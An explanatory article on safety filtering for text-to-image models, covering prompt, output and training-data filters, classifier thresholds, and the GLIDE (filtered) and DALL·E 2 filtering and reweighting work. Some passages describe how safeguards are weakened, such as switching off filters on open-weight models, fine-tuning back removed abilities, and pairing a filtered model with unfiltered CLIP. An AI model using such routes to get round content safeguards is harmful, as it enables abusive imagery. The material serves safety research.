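# Prompt filtering and training-data filtering against harmful images in text-to-image generation

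## How text-to-image models work and where filters act

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written request, the prompt, into a new picture. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, much of it from the web. OpenAI used hundreds of millions of them for DALL·E 2, its 2022 model. The web contains plenty of pornography, gore and hateful material, and some users ask for such images. Two of the main defences are training-data filtering, which removes images and their captions from the training set before training begins, and prompt filtering, which checks the user's text and can block the request before the model makes an image.

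Harmful images fall into several kinds. Sexual images are most serious when they show children or real people who did not consent. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, cite a rise in reports involving generative AI to the main US child-protection tipline from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, though that count also includes grooming guides and "nudify" apps. Violent images include gore, cruelty and self-harm. Hateful images include extremist symbols and pictures that demean a group. Deceptive images are realistic fakes of real people, places or events, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the risk they pose grows with picture quality. Which images count as unwanted depends partly on each developer's rules, and sometimes on facts the picture doesn't show. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its 2024 report on synthetic content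 that lack of consent is the defining feature of abusive intimate images, and that an image rarely shows whether its subject consented.

### From noise to a picture

Most leading image models of the early 2020s were diffusion models. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes the method for an early OpenAI model of the same name. The training program takes a captioned image and adds a little random noise at each of many steps, until only static remains. Because the program generated the noise, it has an exact record of it. The network receives a noisy version of the image, the step number and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise, and repeats this over the whole collection of captioned images.

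To make a new picture, the system runs the process backwards. It starts with pure static, has the network predict the noise, removes some of that noise and repeats. No original image lies under the static, so the result is a new picture of a kind the training images make likely.

The caption steers each step. A text encoder, a separate part of the network, converts the words into lists of numbers, and these feed into the layers that predict the noise. Over many examples the network picks up which visual patterns go with which words. On its own this steering tends to be weak, so developers strengthen it with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During part of the training, the program sometimes swaps the caption for an empty one (GLIDE's developers did this for 20% of captions in a later training stage). The same network thus learns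 to predict noise both with a caption and without. When a user asks for a picture, the system makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

ε̂(xₜ | c) = ε(xₜ | ∅) + s · [ε(xₜ | c) − ε(xₜ | ∅)]

Here xₜ is the picture at step t, still partly noise; c is the prompt; and ∅ is the empty caption. The network predicts the noise as ε(xₜ | c) with the prompt and ε(xₜ | ∅) without it, so the bracket is the difference that the prompt makes. The guidance scale s, which is 1 or more, multiplies that difference, and ε̂ is the prediction that the system uses. With s = 1, ε̂ is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Nichol and colleagues used s = 3 for sample images. At that setting, if the network predicts 0.4 for some pixel without the prompt and 0.5 with it, the guided value is 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight w, where s = 1 + w.) A higher scale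 gives pictures that fit the prompt better but vary less.

Newer systems build image generation into a general language model. In March 2025 OpenAI moved from its DALL·E series to image generation inside GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT (*Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025). OpenAI describes the new generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model produces words. Other developers still use diffusion. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes designs in which one network processes text and images together but makes the image by diffusion from designs in which a language model processes the request and passes its internal representation to a separate diffusion network. Users of these systems can now often supply a picture for editing along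 with their text, so a safety check on the text alone covers only part of the request.

### Three points at which a developer can act

A developer can act on the training data, on the prompt and on the finished image. NIST uses the same division.

Developers filter training data before they train the model. They can remove whatever an automatic check flags, exclude whole websites with a bad record, or train only on vetted sources such as licensed stock photographs. The last option is expensive and may not yield enough images for a large model.

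Prompt-level measures act on each request. The simplest is a blocklist, a list of words or names that trigger a refusal. Blocklists are rigid because many words have both a harmless and a harmful meaning, and a list ignores the rest of the sentence. A more flexible filter scores the text as a whole. A developer can also use prompt rewriting, which changes the user's text before it reaches the image model.

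An output filter checks the finished image and can stop the service from showing it. Its advantage is that it judges the actual picture, but the model has to generate that picture first. Large services now combine all of these filters. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI filters the training data, checks the request before it reaches the image model, checks the text and any uploaded pictures again as they enter the model, and checks the result before the user sees it.

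### What the model can do and what a service will deliver

Filtering the training data changes the model itself. A network trained on no pictures of a thing has little basis for drawing it, regardless of who runs the model or what they type. The guidance formula gives a rough idea of why. The term in brackets contains only what the network learned to associate with the words of the prompt, and multiplying it by s doesn't add what is missing. Prompt filters and output filters leave the network unchanged, so it can still make the picture, and the filters only control whether the service delivers it.

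In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested how much filtering the training data reduces a model's ability to produce unsafe images. They trained the same model several times on about eight million images, changing only the share of unsafe ones, and then generated 10,000 pictures with each version. Nine in ten prompts were aimed at unsafe content. A classifier judged 16.6% of the pictures unsafe when the training set contained no flagged images, 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. For harmless prompts, the rate stayed around 1% in every version.

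The share of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of generated pictures were unsafe when the training set held eight million images, and 26.2% when it held one million. The effect was strongest for nudity and sexual content and hardly present for hate and self-harm. This may be because generating nudity and sexual content depends on training examples, while a hateful picture often consists of ordinary things in a nasty arrangement.

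Friedrich and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that dropped every training image flagged by any of four classifiers, but the rate of unsafe pictures fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They suspect that the model combines harmless things it learned separately into unsafe pictures. The exact percentages deserve some caution, since the four classifiers disagreed by about a factor of two on how many pictures were unsafe, and the main training sets consisted of AI-generated images. But all four found the fewest unsafe pictures from the fully filtered model. Filtering therefore appears to reduce a model's ability to produce unsafe pictures, but it does not guarantee that the model cannot produce them.

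The distinction matters most when people can run the model themselves. Users reach a closed-weight model only through the developer's service, so every request goes through the developer's filters, and the developer can suspend accounts or tighten a rule when a new form of abuse appears. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer may supply filters with it, which help people who want them, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that anyone running the model can switch them off, that nobody can monitor its use centrally, and that its spread is irreversible.

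Kamachee and colleagues see this difference in two models released in 2022. OpenAI offered DALL·E 2 only through its own service, and the researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights a few months later, and altered versions became effective tools for making such images. The comparison does not isolate the effect of open weights, because early versions of Stable Diffusion were also trained on a substantial amount of sexual material.

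For an open-weight model, the training data is the most durable place to act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann, Oskar Galeev and more than 100 contributors, calls training-data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples, can still put back what filtering left out. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough of it always will, but argue for filtering because it makes misuse more work. Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe when no one intends it to. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on attractive images that all four classifiers had passed as safe, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It remained safer than the other models after the same fine-tuning,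 but by a smaller margin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models as a gap in the evidence.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Most of these filters rely on a classifier, a model that gives an image or text a score for belonging to a category such as violence. The developer chooses a threshold, and the filter flags any item that scores above it. Two rates measure how well the filter works. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

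Suppose a developer has a billion images, 1% of them unwanted, and a filter that catches 99% of the unwanted images but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Unwanted images | Harmless images |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the collection | 10,000,000 | 990,000,000 |
| Filter removes | 9,900,000 | 49,500,000 |
| Filter leaves | 100,000 | 940,500,000 |

The filter misses 100,000 unwanted images and discards 49.5 million harmless ones. Five in every six images it removes are harmless, because the collection had far more harmless images to begin with. But unwanted images now make up about one in 9,400 of the collection, down from one in 100. If that share drives a model's behaviour, as the experiment above suggests, this is a large improvement. The lower share is much less reassuring if the missed images are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because even possessing them is generally illegal.

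Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A higher threshold might cut the false positive rate to 1% and recall to 90%. The filter would then discard only 9.9 million harmless images, but leave a million unwanted ones. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI chose to lose good images rather than keep bad ones, reasoning that a developer can train a model on more material later but will struggle to remove what it has already learned. However, heavy filtering may make the model worse for ordinary uses. NIST cites research in which such filtering lowered image quality. Friedrich and colleagues measured no loss, but their main filter removed only about 1% of the images, a much smaller share than in the example.

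A false positive rate that is tolerable when filtering training data may be too high for a prompt filter on a public service. Users don't notice that a particular photograph is missing from a model's training set, but a prompt filter with a 5% false positive rate rejects one harmless request in twenty. When the developer's own rules allow the request, this is over-refusal, and users notice it.

Recall is also the harder of the two numbers to measure, because someone has to find the items that the filter missed. In a large collection these are rare, and human labellers disagree about the borderline ones. For CSAM, the law also restricts who may assemble a test set. A published recall figure therefore depends heavily on the test used. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, for example, gives recall as the share of rule-breaking images that either the prompt check or the image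 check caught. OpenAI wrote the test prompts to provoke violations, and they do not resemble ordinary traffic.

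## GLIDE in 2021: a training set without people

When Nichol and colleagues presented GLIDE in December 2021, OpenAI did not release the full model. It has 3.5 billion parameters and generates 64×64-pixel images, which a second network enlarges to 256×256. Human judges preferred its images to those of DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier image model, 87% of the time for realism and 69% for how well they matched the caption. The researchers expected that releasing the model without safeguards would greatly reduce the skill needed to make convincing disinformation and deepfakes.

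OpenAI instead released the code and weights for a much smaller model of 300 million parameters, called GLIDE (filtered). Before training it, the researchers removed pictures of people, violent objects and some hate symbols from the data. The paper doesn't test a prompt filter, so its results are evidence only about training data.

The unusually broad people filter was meant to remove every picture of a person, however innocent, to weaken the model in the many harmful uses that centre on people. This breadth might help with a problem that Friedrich and colleagues suspected in their own filtered model, that it combined harmless things into unsafe pictures. Deepfakes and sexual images both need a person, so a model that cannot draw people lacks a necessary part of each.

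The training images came from a new collection of several hundred million internet pictures, largely separate from the data used to train DALL·E and the full GLIDE model. About 67 million remained after filtering, according to the model card that OpenAI published with the weights. The filters therefore removed well over half of the collection, though OpenAI doesn't say how many images each filter removed.

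### The people filter

Nobody could sort several hundred million images by hand, so the researchers labelled several thousand, drawn at random from the collection, according to whether they showed a human or a human-like object. They then trained a classifier on the labelled images.

A few thousand examples are too few to train a good image classifier from scratch, so the researchers used CLIP, a network that OpenAI had already trained on a very large set of images and captions. CLIP turns each image or caption into a list of numbers, and its training makes the lists for an image and its caption similar. The numbers for an image, called its features, therefore hold a lot of information about what the image shows, and the classifier only has to learn which features indicate that an image contains people.

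The program resized each image so that the shorter side measured 224 pixels. It then took three crops along the longer side, one at each end and one in the middle, so that a person at the edge of a wide photograph would still appear in at least one. CLIP computed features for each crop, and the program averaged the three sets of features into one.

The final step was a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups of labelled examples. In its usual form, the version that the researchers chose computes a score like this:

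score(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here x and xᵢ are the features of the new image and of a labelled example. The label yᵢ is +1 if the example shows people and −1 if it doesn't, and the weight αᵢ is set in training. The exponential is close to 1 when the two images are similar and close to 0 when they are very different, and γ controls how quickly it falls as the difference grows. The examples most similar to the new image therefore count most toward the score. The filter removes the image if the score is above zero.

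The bias b shifts the boundary. A higher b makes the filter remove more images, as a lower threshold would. Nichol and colleagues tuned b until the filter missed fewer than 1% of the images with people, a recall above 99%. They report no false positive rate, so it is unclear how many images without people the filter also removed.

The researchers wanted the filter to work in all settings and for people of all demographic groups, which face detectors of the time often failed to do. Their first version missed some people in poor light or behind an obstruction. It used a CLIP network that divides an image into patches 32 pixels wide. They switched to one with 16-pixel patches, which gives four times as many patches, and the new filter caught every case they had seen the old one miss. They didn't publish results by demographic group.

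### Violent objects and hate symbols

People are common in internet pictures, so a random sample contains plenty of examples. Violent images are much rarer, so the researchers searched the collection using CLIP, which can compare a phrase with an image, and words such as "weapon" and "violence". They then trained another support vector machine on the few hundred examples they found, with and without violent content.

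The researchers then improved the classifier in rounds, each time using its scores to pick a few hundred more images near the decision boundary, where its predictions were least certain. They labelled these images and trained the classifier again. This is a form of active learning, and it saves labour because labelling a doubtful image moves the boundary more than labelling an obvious one. After several rounds, they again tuned the bias to miss fewer than 1% of the positive examples.

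The method could miss a kind of violent image if the first search overlooked it and the classifier confidently scored such images as harmless. Those images would lie far from the boundary, so no one would label them. The 1% figure doesn't cover this risk because it describes only the examples the researchers had found.

The same search for hate symbols turned up very few relevant images, from which the researchers inferred that their data sources had already removed such material. They used a search engine to collect pictures of two symbols prevalent in the United States, the swastika and the Confederate flag, and trained a classifier on them. When they looked for more examples near the classifier's decision boundary, they found only negative ones. They tuned the classifier to the same 1% target, but on the set of pictures they had assembled.

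This filter is the weakest of the three. Nichol and colleagues expect it to have a strong American and Western bias, and they think the training data probably still contains other hateful symbols. OpenAI warns in the model card that the model may be more likely to generate hate symbols other than the two filtered out, although it is less able to draw symbols of any kind.

### What a clean sample can show

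The researchers tested the people filter on a separate batch of 1,024 images. They checked the images it had classified as free of people and found no one in them. The violence filter also missed no violent images in a batch of 1,024. The paper reports no such test for the hate-symbol filter.

A clean sample doesn't prove that the filter misses nothing. If a share p of the kept images contained people, the chance of finding none among n inspected images would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when p is larger than about 3/n. At 95% confidence, a clean sample of 1,024 images cannot rule out that up to about 0.3% of the kept images contain people. This calculation is not in the paper, which gives only the batch size and the result.

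The real limit is higher, because the researchers inspected only the images that passed the filter and don't report how many of the 1,024 did. The table shows the same calculation for three possible counts, on the assumption that the batch was a random sample.

| Share of the batch that the filter kept | Images inspected | Miss rate that the test cannot exclude | Pictures of people this would leave among 67 million |
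|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1,024 | 0.29% | 196,000 |
| Half | 512 | 0.58% | 391,000 |
| A quarter | 256 | 1.16% | 779,000 |

The true numbers may be far below these upper limits, but a spot check of about a thousand images is too small to show that a collection of 67 million contains no pictures of people, or even only a few thousand.

The test is even weaker for violence. If one image in a hundred was violent, a random batch of 1,024 would contain about ten violent images. A filter that caught only 75% of violent images would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. A clean result is therefore possible even with recall well below the 99% that the researchers aimed for.

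### What the released model could not draw

The trained model's behaviour is better evidence, since a few missed pictures matter little if the model learns nothing usable from them. Nichol and colleagues tried to make GLIDE (filtered) produce people using adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke a failure. None of the prompts they tried produced a recognizable human, and they concluded that the people filter had missed few enough images for its purpose.

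The GLIDE paper doesn't report how many prompts were tried or a success rate for a comparable unfiltered model, so the size of the filtering's effect is unknown. *DE-FAKE* (2022), an outside study of how to detect AI-generated images, also describes the released model as poor at handling prompts about people and attributes this to the filtering. The GLIDE paper gives no comparable result for violent objects from the model on its own.

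The researchers also checked whether the model copied its training images. They generated pictures for 30,000 captions from the training set and used CLIP to measure how close each picture was to the original. They inspected the closest pairs and found no faithful copies.

Part of the model's weakness comes from its size. To separate the effect of size from that of data filtering, Nichol and colleagues trained another 300-million-parameter model, GLIDE (small), on the full model's data. Human judges compared the two models, each at its best guidance scale. For realism, the full model scored about 105 points higher on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, which corresponds to winning about 65% of comparisons. GLIDE (small) could still often produce realistic pictures, despite being more than ten times smaller.

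GLIDE (filtered) also had more trouble than GLIDE (small) combining unusual ideas, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. It drew less faithful versions of an orange triangle and the recycling symbol, though no filter had targeted either. Nichol and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset was responsible. GLIDE (small) was trained on the DALL·E dataset, which *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI's paper on DALL·E 2, puts at about 250 million images, nearly four times as many as the filtered set.

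Another possible cause is the hate-symbol filter. It was tuned to catch nearly every example of two simple graphic designs, so it may also have removed many harmless images, but no one outside OpenAI can check this without a false positive rate. The comparison between the two small models doesn't isolate the effect of the filters either, because their training images came from largely different collections. It shows what the released model did worse, but not how much of that came from removing people, having fewer images or changing the source.

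Standard tests are little help in measuring how much the filtering weakened the model, because many of their prompts involve people. OpenAI therefore gives no quantitative scores for GLIDE (filtered). In the model card, it acknowledges that the model has less knowledge of the world, especially of anything involving people, and advises against commercial use.

Kather, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues independently tested the public model on medical subjects in *Medical domain knowledge in domain-agnostic generative AI* (2022). They wrote 274 prompts, generated four images for each and asked three medical experts to rate the best of the four from 0 (completely wrong) to 4 (perfectly correct). Images imitating microscope views of tissue had median scores of 3 for style and 2 for content. X-rays and other scans scored poorly on both. Kather and colleagues think the training set contained too few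 medical images, and they had no unfiltered model for comparison. Still, their results suggest that a model trained without pictures of people can learn something about the human body.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) read GLIDE's red-teaming result as a sign that removing all people from the training data is enough to stop users from getting harmful pictures of people by prompting alone. They also point out that such a model is far less general than any existing commercial or open model, so they tested a narrower filter that removes only children. Removing all people seems too restrictive for a general-purpose product, because people appear in a large share of what users want to draw.

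### Stereotypes, editing and combination with other models

GLIDE (filtered) still reproduced stereotypes about people after images of people were removed from its training data. It produced more pink toys and stuffed animals when prompted for toys for girls than for toys for boys. When prompted for a religious place, it tended to produce buildings that looked like churches. Nichol and colleagues conclude that the biases in image collections extend beyond the pictures of people, and add that their own filtering choices may have introduced some.

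Guidance strengthened the bias towards churches. If most of the training images with religious captions show churches, a religious prompt shifts the picture towards churches, and a higher guidance scale increases that shift.

The model also kept its ability to do inpainting, in which the user supplies a photograph, erases part of it and describes what should fill the gap. The photograph can show a real person even though the model can't draw one, so filtering people out of the training data does little to prevent misleading edits to the person's surroundings. Nichol and colleagues call the misuse of inpainting an important subject for further research but report no tests of it. This is a serious gap, since they withheld the full model partly because it let unskilled users make convincing edits.

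The researchers tested the filtered model, GLIDE (filtered), with the public version of CLIP, which had learned from unfiltered data that included images of people. CLIP can steer image generation. While the image is forming, CLIP scores how well it matches the prompt, and the program adjusts the image to raise the score. Together, the two models produced some recognizable facial expressions and some hateful imagery. The researchers call this a limitation of their filtering approach.

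The result shows that removing people from one model's training data protects only that model. The other model can supply part of the missing knowledge, and ordinary systems also combine models in this way. Creţu and colleagues note that developers usually train the image network from scratch and reuse a finished text encoder. GLIDE's developers trained the text encoder along with the rest. When Friedrich and colleagues replaced the text encoder of their fully filtered model with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had modified for safety, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. They attribute the remaining unsafe pictures mainly to the image network.

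To test whether the leak through CLIP let people do anything they could not already do, Nichol and colleagues paired the same public CLIP with an already public image model trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The pictures were of roughly the same quality and often more recognizable, so someone who wanted such images gained little or nothing from the release of GLIDE (filtered). OpenAI also released a new CLIP model, trained on filtered data, with GLIDE. On the prompts the researchers tried, it did not produce noticeably better violent images or images of people than existing public CLIP models.

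This is a reasonable argument for that release, but it is about added risk and doesn't show that the filter worked. Its strength also depends on when it is made. If each developer asks only whether its model is worse than those already available, the standard falls whenever someone releases one with weaker safeguards. Friedrich and colleagues ran their mostly adversarial prompts on 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year.

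Open weights also allow others to train the model further. LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes open image datasets, did this with GLIDE (filtered) and released several new versions. In one round of training, it excluded images marked as sexual and captions containing slurs, but its list of exclusions does not mention people. A later round used about 2.5 million captioned images, far fewer than the original 67 million. LAION published sample pictures from the old and new models for a prompt about people, but these don't measure how far the ability to draw people returned. LAION was trying to make a more useful model, and many people had ordinary reasons to want the ability OpenAI had removed.

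OpenAI's next image model, DALL·E 2, used the architecture of the 3.5-billion-parameter GLIDE model for the part that draws the picture. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company reused its method of building filters to target sexual and violent images, but kept images of people in the training data.

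## DALL·E 2 in 2022: removing sexual and violent images and correcting the side effects

Keeping people in the training data made DALL·E 2 far more useful than GLIDE (filtered), but it also made filtering harder. GLIDE's people filter only had to detect a person, while the new filters had to distinguish a sexual picture from an ordinary one of someone in swimwear. In June 2022, OpenAI described how it had removed sexual and graphically violent images from the training data. It expected that an unfiltered model would produce explicit pictures on request and might sometimes produce them for harmless prompts too.

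OpenAI filtered the training data for the public version of DALL·E 2, but the quality scores in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* are for research versions. For the public version, OpenAI also changed the architecture, trained for longer and used a larger dataset, which it filtered for visual appeal as well as safety. The published scores therefore don't show how the safety filtering affected image quality.

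### Building the filters

OpenAI first wrote a specification of each category, then gathered a few hundred examples, some that fit the category and some that didn't. As with GLIDE, the developers then enlarged the set by active learning. They had labelled images near the decision boundary for GLIDE, but for DALL·E 2 they used one technique to reduce false positives and another to reduce misses.

To reduce false positives, OpenAI set the classifier's threshold low enough to give nearly 100% recall on the examples it had, then asked people to label the flagged images. Most were harmless, so each round supplied more examples of images the classifier had wrongly flagged, and the labellers saw less disturbing material. But labellers never see images that score below the threshold, so this technique can't find harmful images that the classifier misses.

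To find harmful images that the classifier missed, the developers first looked for the kinds it tended to get wrong among those they had already labelled. A classifier usually does well on the images it learned from, so they used cross-validation, training it on part of the labelled set and testing it on the rest. They repeated this with different splits, training hundreds of versions, and found that some harmful images tended to be classified as harmless. A program then searched the unlabelled collection for the pictures most similar to these, and people labelled what it found. OpenAI had enough computing power to do this in minutes.

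The GLIDE method could miss a whole kind of violent image if the classifier confidently scored it as harmless. The search can find such images if at least one labelled example resembles them, but both techniques could still miss a kind of image with no labelled example.

### A threshold that favours recall

OpenAI set the final threshold to favour recall, reasoning that adding data later is easier than removing what a model has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and OpenAI acknowledges that most of those images did not break its content policy.

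OpenAI reports neither the recall nor the false positive rate, but these two facts allow a rough estimate of the false positive rate. If between half and all of the removed images were harmless, the filters wrongly removed between 2.5% and 5% of the dataset. Nearly everything in the dataset was harmless, so the false positive rate was also roughly between 2.5% and 5%. In a collection of 400 million images, that would mean discarding 10 to 20 million harmless ones. Recall can't be estimated in a similar way because it depends on how many harmful images the filters missed.

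A classifier makes most of its mistakes on images that somewhat resemble the harmful ones, so the harmless images it removes are not a random sample. Losing a random 5% of the training data would hardly change a model, but losing these images distorts the collection it learns from. The argument about forgetting leaves out this distortion. A developer can restore the images later, but until then the model learns from the distorted collection.

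### What the filtered model drew

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. This comparison is cleaner than the 2021 one between GLIDE (small) and GLIDE (filtered), whose training images came largely from different collections. The model trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit or graphic content when prompted for it.

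That result is only qualitative. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, the share of explicit pictures from either model or how it judged them. The share could have fallen from 90% to 80% or to 1%. OpenAI also reports no such comparison for DALL·E 2 itself, which was a different model. The later experiment by Friedrich and colleagues suggests a real but partial effect, though it used different data and another model.

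In one published example, the filtering affected more than its target. The filtered model almost never drew guns for the prompt "military protest", according to an OpenAI caption reproduced in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* (Bouchard, 2022). A soldier carrying a rifle is not in itself graphic violence, but the violence filter had presumably removed many pictures with guns in them, so the model left out an ordinary part of the scene.

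### Fewer women in the training data

OpenAI noticed a more troubling side effect of filtering with the prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered model generated more images of men than of women, which OpenAI mostly attributes to the training data. The filtered model generated images of men almost exclusively, although the two filters targeted only sexual and violent images.

The filters examined only the images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI could compare how often certain words appeared in captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

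If each word had appeared in 1,000 captions before filtering, 860 captions with "woman" and 940 with "man" would remain, or about 91 with "woman" for every 100 with "man". This shift seems small beside the change in the CEO pictures. An average over all captions can hide a much larger loss in one kind of picture, such as women in office clothes. Guidance may also have contributed, since it had strengthened GLIDE's bias towards churches. OpenAI gives no counts for the CEO pictures, so it is hard to say how large the discrepancy is.

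OpenAI suggests two reasons why filtering removed more images of women. The collection may show women in sexualised settings more often than men, even if it contains equal numbers of both. Even a filter that made no mistakes would then remove more images of women. The classifiers may also be biased and wrongly flag harmless pictures of women more often. A better classifier would fix only this second cause.

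In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) found this kind of bias in three classifiers that other developers use to filter datasets or generated images. They ran the classifiers on two collections of photographs in which annotators had recorded each person's perceived gender. They treated all the photographs as harmless, so they counted every flag as a false positive.

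| Classifier | Web photographs: women | Web photographs: men | MSCOCO photographs: women | MSCOCO photographs: men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier, a small network that scores CLIP's features much as the GLIDE filters did, has the largest gap. It flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people. Most of the women that it and the other classifiers flagged were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture raised CLIP-classifier's score and found that they were mainly faces, especially women's. In one picture, the score depended on a woman's face even though the man beside her was wearing much less.

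Filtering the web photographs with this classifier would lower the share showing women from 36% to about 32%. Some of those photographs may have been borderline, which would exaggerate the false positive rates. Leu and colleagues also didn't test OpenAI's classifiers, so their audit makes OpenAI's second explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

In a 2022 article held by the AI Incident Database, a Vox journalist described the loss of women from the pictures as a separate harm, that of erasure. OpenAI had wanted to filter sexual content partly because such content could harm women disproportionately. Creţu and colleagues found a related side effect in 2025, when removing children from the training data also changed who appeared in pictures of a "woman" or a "mother".

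### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI tried to correct the imbalance by reweighting the training images. During training, each image contributes a loss, which measures how far the network's prediction was from the right answer. Doubling an image's loss has much the same effect as putting the image in the dataset twice. Giving extra weight to the remaining images of an under-represented kind can therefore make up for the ones the filter removed.

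The developers want the weighted average loss over the filtered dataset to match the ordinary average over the unfiltered one. Let pᵤ(x) be the probability of drawing image x at random from the unfiltered dataset, p_f(x) the probability of drawing it from the filtered one, and ℓ(x) its loss. For images of a kind that appears in both datasets,

Σ pᵤ(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p_f(x) · [pᵤ(x) / p_f(x)] · ℓ(x)

so the weight is w(x) = pᵤ(x) / p_f(x). A kind of picture that has become half as common gets a weight of 2. If the filter removed every picture of some kind, p_f is zero and no weight can bring it back.

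Nobody can calculate such probabilities directly for photographs. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, estimated the ratio with a classifier, and OpenAI used a similar approach. The developers draw equal numbers of images from the two datasets and train a classifier to predict which dataset each image came from. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier gives these probabilities:

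P(unfiltered | x) = ½ pᵤ(x) / [½ pᵤ(x) + ½ p_f(x)]

P(filtered | x) = ½ p_f(x) / [½ pᵤ(x) + ½ p_f(x)]

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels the halves and the denominators:

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x) = pᵤ(x) / p_f(x)

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half dogs and half cats, and a filter that removes 75% of the dogs but only 50% of the cats. The calculation below starts with 1,000 images of each.

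| | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images before filtering | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Images after filtering | 250 | 500 |
| Share before filtering | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share after filtering | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| P(unfiltered given the image) | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Images after filtering × weight | 375 | 375 |

OpenAI's version of the example doubles the loss for dogs. This restores the same balance, because only the ratio between the weights matters, and 1.5 is twice 0.75.

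The method depends on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. Choi and colleagues recommend checking them on images kept out of training, where about 80% of those that score 0.8 should come from the unfiltered dataset. They also warn that a few large weights can make training less stable, though they didn't see this in their own experiments.

### Why the classifier had to be weak

OpenAI avoided a powerful classifier for this step because it might learn the exact rule that the filters applied, and the weights would then correct nothing. If the filter keeps a share k of all images, each remaining image is 1/k times as likely to come up in a random draw from the filtered dataset as in one from the unfiltered dataset, so the formula gives it a weight of k. If the filter removed 5% of the images, a perfect classifier would give every remaining image a weight of 0.95, whether it showed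 a woman or a man, and the balance between them would not change.

A useful classifier recognises broad kinds of picture but can't predict whether the filter would remove a particular one. It therefore gives every picture of a kind the same weight, k divided by the share of that kind that the filter kept. In the cats and dogs example, the filter kept 37.5% of all images and 25% of the dogs, so the weight for each dog picture is again 0.375 / 0.25 = 1.5.

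OpenAI therefore used a linear probe on a small CLIP model. A linear probe multiplies each of CLIP's features by a fixed number, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. It can detect that a kind of picture has become rarer, but it is too simple to learn the detailed boundary between the images a filter keeps and those it removes. The developers didn't have to specify gender as something to look for, so the probe could also correct imbalances they hadn't thought of. It can't correct differences too subtle for it to detect.

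Reweighting also partly counteracts the filter, because it gives the largest weights to the surviving images that most resemble the ones the filter removed. Many of these are harmless pictures of women, which OpenAI wanted to restore, but others are explicit pictures that the filter missed. With k at 0.95, a picture gets a weight of 4 if the filter removed about three quarters of the pictures like it. An explicit picture with that weight affects the model as much as four ordinary pictures would. OpenAI doesn't report whether the model drew more explicit content after reweighting, so it is difficult to judge how much the correction reduced safety.

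### How well the correction worked

OpenAI fine-tuned its filtered GLIDE model with the new weights. The model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found earlier. OpenAI gives no numbers for this either.

The company repeated its word count, this time multiplying each caption's count by its image's weight. For most of the words it checked, the change caused by filtering became smaller. The reductions for "man" and "woman" became 1% and −1%, with the minus sign indicating a slight increase from before filtering. It is unclear which new figure belongs to which word, because OpenAI's sentence lists the two words in one order and their earlier figures in the other. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* gives 1% for "woman" and −1% for "man". Either way, the gap between the words fell from eight percentage points to two.

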